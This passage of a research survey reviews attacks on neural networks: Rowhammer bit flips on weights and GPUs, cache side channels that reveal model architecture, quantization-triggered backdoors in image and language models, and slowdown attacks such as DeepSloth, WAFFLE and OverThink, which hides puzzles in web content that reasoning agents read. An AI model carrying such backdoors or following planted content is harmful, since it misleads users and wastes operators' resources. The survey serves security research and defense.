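Later work found that even one flip could be enough. An 8-bit network also needs scaling factors to bring each layer's output back into the 8-bit range. Gongye and Fei (2024), in *One Flip Away from Chaos*, give the example of a factor of 134, which becomes 6 if its top bit flips. The layer then divides its output by far too small a number, and most of the results hit the upper or lower limit. When they flipped the top bit of each layer's scaling factor in ResNet-18, more than half of the flips reduced the network to guessing.

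These flips do not contradict the earlier result of zero, which covered only a network's parameters. Gongye and Fei likewise found that flips in 8-bit weights rarely did much harm. A network also has far fewer scaling factors than weights, so an attacker flipping bits at random would seldom hit one.

Gongye and Fei also tested every bit in the file of a tiny digit-reading network built for a commercial AI chip, including the code that tells the chip what to compute. About 21% of the flips seriously reduced accuracy, made the program fail or froze the device. Weights and biases made up only a tenth of the file, so the share may be quite different in a large network. They flipped the bits by editing the file, so they did not test whether Rowhammer could reach them.

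Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) found in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* that 8-bit weights could also be single points of failure. They attacked the sign bit, which determines whether a number is positive or negative. Flipping one chosen sign bit removed 99.4% of the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18.

Hong and colleagues had dismissed sign flips because such a flip changes a typical parameter by at most 2. Their conclusion held for their small networks, but they had tested only the top exponent bit in the ImageNet networks, so they could not have seen this weakness there.

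Galil and colleagues' simplest method picks which parameters to attack without running the network. It chooses the largest ones in the early layers, where an error spreads through all the later layers. Two sign flips reduced the accuracy of a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, from 78% to 0% on a set of 50 mathematics questions, and the model began repeating the same sentence. Flipping the top exponent bit of a random parameter instead reduced accuracy to 6%, much like the damage in *Terminal Brain Damage*. Flips can also weaken a language model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

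The attacker in this study can already write to the model's stored parameters, for instance through malicious software with full control of the machine. With that access, she could replace the whole model. The small number of flips matters more if she has only Rowhammer, which allows few flips, or if she wants to avoid obvious changes.

### Protecting the parameters that matter most

Because flipping bits in a few parameters causes most of the harm, a defender can concentrate on protecting those. Galil and colleagues used their ranking to choose 1% of the parameters to protect, then let Rakin's attack flip up to ten bits. The average loss of accuracy fell from 89% to zero in ResNet-18 and from 94% to 1% in ResNet-50. They write that this protection stopped the attack on every model, but in their results MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, still lost 44%.

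Hong has also worked on training networks to be less fragile. With him, Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, added a penalty to the usual training loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures the network's errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. Its trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, summarizes that curvature in one number, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The team estimated the trace from the directions in which the loss curves most. With the penalty, training favors parameters for which a change does less harm.

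With the method, 20–50% fewer bits could cause a near-total loss of accuracy, and attackers needed two to three times as many flips to do the same damage. Accuracy stayed about the same. In a small digit-reading network, the share of vulnerable parameters fell only from 48% to 39%. Hong's 2019 team had cut that share from 50% to 1.4% in a network of the same size by training with the fixed limit of 6, also without losing accuracy. Pranto and colleagues suggest combining their training with other defenses, which would then have fewer parameters to protect.

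### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Most of this research assumed that the model was in a computer's main memory, but large models usually run on graphics cards, which have their own memory. Graphics memory is harder to hammer because it responds more slowly and refreshes more often. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) nevertheless produced eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they tested on an NVIDIA A6000, a card that some cloud companies rent out.

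That was enough to attack the same five ImageNet networks that Hong's team had studied. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a parameter reduced accuracy by 56–80%. The parameters were 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have the weakness that 8-bit storage removes. The attack provided the physical demonstration that *Terminal Brain Damage* had lacked, on hardware that people use for machine learning.

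The attack worked only if the attacker and victim shared a card and error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let memory detect and repair some errors. It can slow a card down and leave less memory for data, and some cloud companies let customers disable it.

*GPUBreach* (2026) describes a more powerful attack, which uses Rowhammer bit flips to corrupt the tables that control access to a graphics card's memory. The attacker can then read and change anything in that memory, and can go on to gain higher privileges on the main computer. This makes Rowhammer more dangerous, but an attacker who could steal or replace the whole model has less reason to corrupt its parameters.

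According to *GPUThor* (2026), ECC had been enough to stop *GPUBreach* and the three other published attacks on graphics cards, because those attacks flipped so few bits. *GPUThor* uses less regular patterns of memory access to attack cards with ECC turned on. Turning on ECC is still sensible, but it may no longer be enough.

### Leaked computations

An attacker who shares a machine with a model can also learn how the model works. In *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020) set out to steal a network's architecture, the arrangement and sizes of its layers. Companies can spend heavily on finding a good one, sometimes through neural architecture search (NAS), in which a computer tries many designs. Knowing the architecture also gives an attacker part of the algorithm knowledge covered by FAIL, which can help them build a better surrogate.

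The leak comes from the cache, a small, fast memory where a processor keeps recently used code and data. Programs on the same machine can share it. If the victim has just used a particular function in a machine-learning library, the attacker can load that function faster. She times these loads repeatedly to learn which operations the model performed, in what order, and roughly how long each took. She doesn't learn the model's parameters, so she still has to train her own copy.

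The same order of operations can come from several architectures, because a network can split into branches and rejoin them. The team's program listed every architecture that fitted the sequence. It then used the timings to work out the layer sizes, since larger calculations take longer, and discarded architectures whose layer sizes did not fit together.

They tried this on MalConv, a malware detector that reads the raw bytes of a file, and ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image-recognition network found by an automated search. The program narrowed 20 candidates to one for MalConv's unusual way of preparing files and 180,224 to one for ProxylessNAS-CPU, and both reconstructions were exact.

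The attacker had to use the same version of the same open-source library as the victim and, for ProxylessNAS-CPU, to know which kinds of layers and building blocks the search could use. Both designs were already public, so the team could check its answers, but a company's secret network might be a harder test.

The team compares the 12 processor hours its reconstruction took with 40,000 hours on graphics processors for a search from scratch. This exaggerates the saving, because the 40,000 hours are for a different network, NASNet. The search that produced ProxylessNAS took 200 hours and started from an existing design.

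Hong and colleagues propose several defenses: adding zeros to calculations, inserting useless operations, changing the order of independent steps, or running decoy networks alongside the real one. All of these use extra computing time or memory. An attacker who watches the model process many inputs could also average out the added zeros and identify the real network among the decoys.

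## Attacks on compressed and early-exit models

Large models take a lot of computation to run. Engineers can reduce it with methods such as quantization, which stores each parameter at lower precision. Quantization gives some protection against flipped bits, but an attacker can exploit the rounding.

Suppose a quantizer rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1. It turns 0.149 and 0.151, which are almost identical, into 0.1 and 0.2, but turns both 0.051 and 0.149, which are much further apart, into 0.1. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can therefore look for weights that make the model behave normally before rounding and harmfully after it.

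### Attacks that start with rounding

Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, a team that included Kaya and Dumitraș, considered an attacker who publishes a trained model for other people to download. A user tests it, finds nothing wrong, and quantizes it to fit on a smaller device. Crude tampering achieved little here. When the team added random noise to the weights of 40 networks, quantizing them reduced accuracy by 13% at most. The attacker has to train the model for the effect she wants:

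$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce}(f(x),y) + \lambda\sum_{i\in B}\big(\alpha-\mathcal{L}_{ce}(Q_i(x),y)\big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the full-precision model, $Q_i$ is the same model quantized to $i$ bits, and $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ measures how wrong a model's predictions are. The first term rewards correct answers at full precision. The second pushes the quantized model's error towards $\alpha$, which the team set to a high value, 5. For comparison, a model that gives equal probability to each of ten categories has an error of about 2.3. $B$ is a set of four precisions, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the user will choose, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

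This version ruins the model's accuracy in general. For chosen errors, the team applied the second term only to one category of images, or to a single image that it wanted the quantized model to mislabel. For a backdoor, it trained the quantized model to respond to a white square in the corner of an image and the full-precision model to ignore it. These are the results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories:

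| Measure | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a normal model | 93.6% | 93.6% | 84.7% |
| Accuracy after the general attack | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy on the attacked category | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Success at mislabeling one chosen image | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Success of the backdoor | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |

The attacks were less reliable at 8 bits on some other networks, because finer rounding leaves smaller errors for the attacker to exploit. The single-image attack worked in only one of ten attempts on MobileNetV2, and the backdoor worked only 31% of the time on VGG16. At 4 bits, both attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time.

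Quantization methods designed to reduce rounding errors did not reliably stop the attacks. Adding random noise to the weights restored the 8-bit model's accuracy but left the backdoor working 98% of the time. Only retraining all the layers consistently removed the attacks' effects. Retraining just the last layer, as in transfer learning, left a network with about 74% accuracy at full precision and 20–24% after quantization.

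Hong and colleagues doubt that many users could retrain a whole model, because retraining requires the training data and enough computing power. A user who had both could train a low-precision model from the start. However, a small part of the training data was enough in the team's own test, so the defense may be more practical than they suggest.

The team also simulated the attack in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. Five of the 100 participants were malicious. After 350 rounds of malicious updates, the 4-bit model's accuracy had fallen from 44% to 26%. In a separate test, the backdoor's success rate rose from 20% to 81%. At full precision, the models still had over 78% accuracy and showed little sign of the backdoor. But quantizing to 4 bits had greatly reduced the model's accuracy even before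 the attack, so few developers would have wanted to use the 4-bit version.

### The same trick in language models

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, extended the idea to language models. Hong's team had trained the harmless and harmful versions together, which earlier researchers had criticized as unstable. Egashira's team trained them one after the other:

1. Train a model to misbehave.
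2. Work out the range of values within which each weight still rounds to the same number.
3. Retrain the full-precision model to behave well, moving any weight that leaves its range back inside.

The quantized model stays exactly as harmful as it was after the first step. At full precision, one code-writing model produced secure code 82.6% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the original, so it would have looked like an improvement. After 8-bit quantization, it produced secure code less than 3% of the time.

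This version covered only methods with a simple rounding rule. In *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025), the team attacked GGUF, a family of formats popular for running language models on personal computers. GGUF adjusts its rounding to each block of weights, so the team could not calculate exact ranges. They instead used estimates based on each weight's rounding error, which worked well enough. Another attack, in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), uses pruning, which shrinks a model by removing weights.

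The obvious defense is to test the quantized model as well as the original. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, built translation models that passed their tests at full precision but confused friendly and hostile forces in military messages in up to 85% of cases after quantization. The messages were computer-generated, which may have made the error easier to teach. The attack worked better with some quantization methods than others, so users have to test the exact version they will run, and they may still miss a behavior they did not think to look for.

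Egashira's team found that adding random noise before quantization stopped the team's 2024 attack on one model without lowering the model's benchmark scores. A tenth as much noise left the attack mostly effective, and ten times as much ruined the model's ability to write code. To find the right amount, a defender would have to measure whether the attack still worked, which is difficult without knowing what the attack does.

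Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, found the same problem in several newer defenses. Their own method runs the model on harmless text, compares what each layer computes before and after quantization, and adds back the largest differences. It greatly reduced the attacks they tested, including a newer one that defeated most earlier defenses. A compact version needed only about 3% more memory. The method relies on the full-precision model being harmless, so it would not remove an ordinary backdoor.

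### Networks that stop early

Another way to save computation is to skip some of a network's layers. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) studied "overthinking", in which a network could give the right answer at an early layer but continues through the rest. They attached six small classifiers to each network, between 15% and 90% of the way through its computation. Each classifier makes a prediction, and if it assigns a high enough probability to one answer, the network stops there.

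The full network was unnecessary for 95% of images in CIFAR-10 and 69% in Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 categories. These figures assume that the network stops as soon as its prediction is correct, which it cannot check in practice. Stopping when its confidence was high cut average computation by more than 50% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 25% on Tiny ImageNet, usually with no loss of accuracy.

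Early exits could also prevent mistakes. In up to half of a network's errors, an earlier layer had the right answer and later layers changed it. One backdoor also caused errors this way, mainly in the last few layers, and early exits raised the network's accuracy on images with the trigger from 12% to 84%.

### DeepSloth

Dumitraș told TechTalks that the group then wondered whether an adversary could "force the system to overthink". *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020), presented at a conference in 2021, describes an attack called DeepSloth that does this. The attacker makes tiny changes to an image, for instance through a compromised camera, so that the network does not stop early.

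To compare networks, the group defined efficacy. Let $E(c)$ be the share of test images that a network finishes after spending a fraction $c$ of its full computation. Efficacy is the area under this curve:

$$\text{efficacy} = \int_0^1 E(c)\,dc$$

It is close to 1 if most images exit very early and 0 if none do. It is roughly the average share of computation that the network saves.

Ordinary evasion attacks don't cause a slowdown because they aim for wrong answers, and a network can be confident in a wrong answer. It then stops early anyway. DeepSloth instead tries to make every exit unsure. It looks for a change $v$ to the image $x$ that minimizes

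$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{ce}\big(F_i(x+v),\,\bar{y}\big), \qquad \bar{y} = \left(\tfrac{1}{m},\ldots,\tfrac{1}{m}\right)$$

where $F_i$ is the prediction at exit $i$ and $m$ is the number of categories. With ten categories, the target is a 10% probability for each, so no exit is confident enough to stop. The attacker can change each pixel by no more than 3% of its range.

The group tested several versions on an early-exit VGG-16 network with CIFAR-10 images:

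| Attack | Efficacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 88% |
| Ordinary evasion, aimed at every exit | 0.85 | 10% |
| DeepSloth | 0.01 | 13% |
| DeepSloth, one change reused on all images | 0.62 | 65% |
| DeepSloth, surrogate trained on 10% of the data | 0.66 | 81% |
| DeepSloth, surrogate with another architecture | 0.63 | 78% |
| DeepSloth, surrogate trained on another dataset | 0.63 | 83% |

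Ordinary evasion attacks made the network faster. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, DeepSloth removed 90–100% of efficacy across the networks tested. It also ruined accuracy, which might alert the owner. A modified version kept accuracy at 81% with an efficacy of 0.02.

Calculating a separate change for each image takes more computation than the victim loses, so the attack is more worthwhile if one change works on many images. Hong and colleagues summarize the loss of efficacy from these reusable changes as 5–45%, but their detailed results are 3–21% for a change that works on all images and 8–50% for one designed for a single category. Random noise caused losses of up to about 3%, roughly the same as the weakest of these attacks.

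The attacks with surrogates varied just as much. An attack prepared on MSDNet, a different early-exit design, slowed the VGG-16 network, but one prepared on the VGG-16 reduced MSDNet's efficacy only from 0.89 to 0.87. That drop is far below the 20–50% that Kaya quoted for attackers with a surrogate.

DeepSloth can do more harm when a developer splits a model between a small device and a cloud server. The device handles the easy images and sends the rest to the server. In the group's test, a device running the first part of MSDNet normally sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images to the server. Under attack, it sent at least 96% of the images from each dataset, and the average delay rose from 0.5 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 7.4 milliseconds for Tiny ImageNet to about 11 milliseconds for both.

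The group describes this as 1.5–5 times the latency, but latency on CIFAR-10 rises about 22-fold. The lower figure seems to compare the added delay with the two milliseconds the attacker spends on each image. Dumitraș warned that such delays could make a monitor for elderly people miss a critical deadline. But in this test, the attack only made the split model as slow as sending every image to a nearby server, so a dangerous delay would require a much slower connection.

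Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, helped only partly. It raised efficacy under attack from 0.01 to between 0.32 and 0.44, but reduced accuracy on normal images from 89% to about 72%. The version that best resisted DeepSloth was also weak against some ordinary evasion attacks. The group suggested flagging users whose inputs miss the early exits unusually often.

### Dumitraș's prediction

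In 2021 Dumitraș expected researchers to find more damaging attacks of this kind. He told TechTalks that "slowdown attacks may become an important threat in the future".

Researchers soon applied the idea to language models that classify text, with attacks such as SlowBERT and WAFFLE. Hong helped develop WAFFLE, which Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023) describe in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*. It replaces a few words with similar ones until the prediction at every exit is uncertain. In one example, changing "He" to "Her" made a sentence pass all 11 early exits. On one of the three designs tested, the attack reduced efficacy from 0.24–0.37 to 0.05–0.17. Adversarial training again failed to prevent the slowdown. Using ChatGPT to clean up the text worked, but running a large language model on every input would defeat the purpose of an early exit.

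These attacks matter only if people use early exits, which they mostly don't in models that generate text. Shen and Zou (2026) write in *River-LLM* that the techniques have been "largely confined to the academic domain so far". A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each layer reuses stored results from earlier tokens. If a token exits early, the layers it skipped have no results for later tokens to use, and filling these gaps takes up much of the time saved. Shen and Zou found that over half of tokens could in theory exit early, but that existing methods hardly made the model faster.

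Another obstacle, which Kaplan (2026) points out in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, is that checking whether the model has settled on a token itself requires a large calculation. According to *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025), existing systems also work poorly when a server processes several requests together, and current models lose a lot of quality when they exit early often. Both *River-LLM* and DREX offer ways around some of these problems, so early exits may yet become common. For now, DeepSloth and WAFFLE have few obvious targets among large language models. These papers do not address how many cameras and sensors use early exits.

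Dumitraș's broader prediction has held up better because of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid puzzles in web pages, code repositories and other material that a model might read while helping a user. The model worked on the puzzle, then answered the user's question correctly. On one set of questions it produced 46 times as many reasoning tokens, and coding agents produced up to 17 times as many. Users often cannot see these tokens, but whoever runs the application pays for them.

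This attack is more practical than DeepSloth because the attacker doesn't need gradients or a copy of the model, and she can plant the text without touching the user's request. It can also do more damage. DeepSloth can at worst make an early-exit network do as much work as an ordinary network, while a reasoning model can keep going until it reaches its output limit. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) applies a similar method to robots, using text placed in their surroundings.

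In *Asking Forever*, Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026) later prolonged whole conversations by altering chatbots so that they kept asking the user for clarification. Because a chatbot rereads the whole conversation at every turn, the computation required rises quickly. Conversations took up to 9.9 times as many turns and 200 times as many input tokens. An attacker can change the model's internal signals as it runs, fine-tune it before release, or flip bits in its memory. Flipping bits in 25 weights made conversations about general questions 3.4 times as long on average, but had much less effect on mathematics problems. Instructing the model to answer directly hardly helped against the stronger versions of the attack.

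All three methods require full access to the model. The experiment stopped every conversation after ten turns, so 9.9 is close to the highest result possible. The fine-tuned models gave usable answers to at most four of 250 mathematics problems, a failure their owners would probably notice. Another language model simulated the users and kept replying however many questions the chatbot asked, whereas a real customer might give up after two or three.
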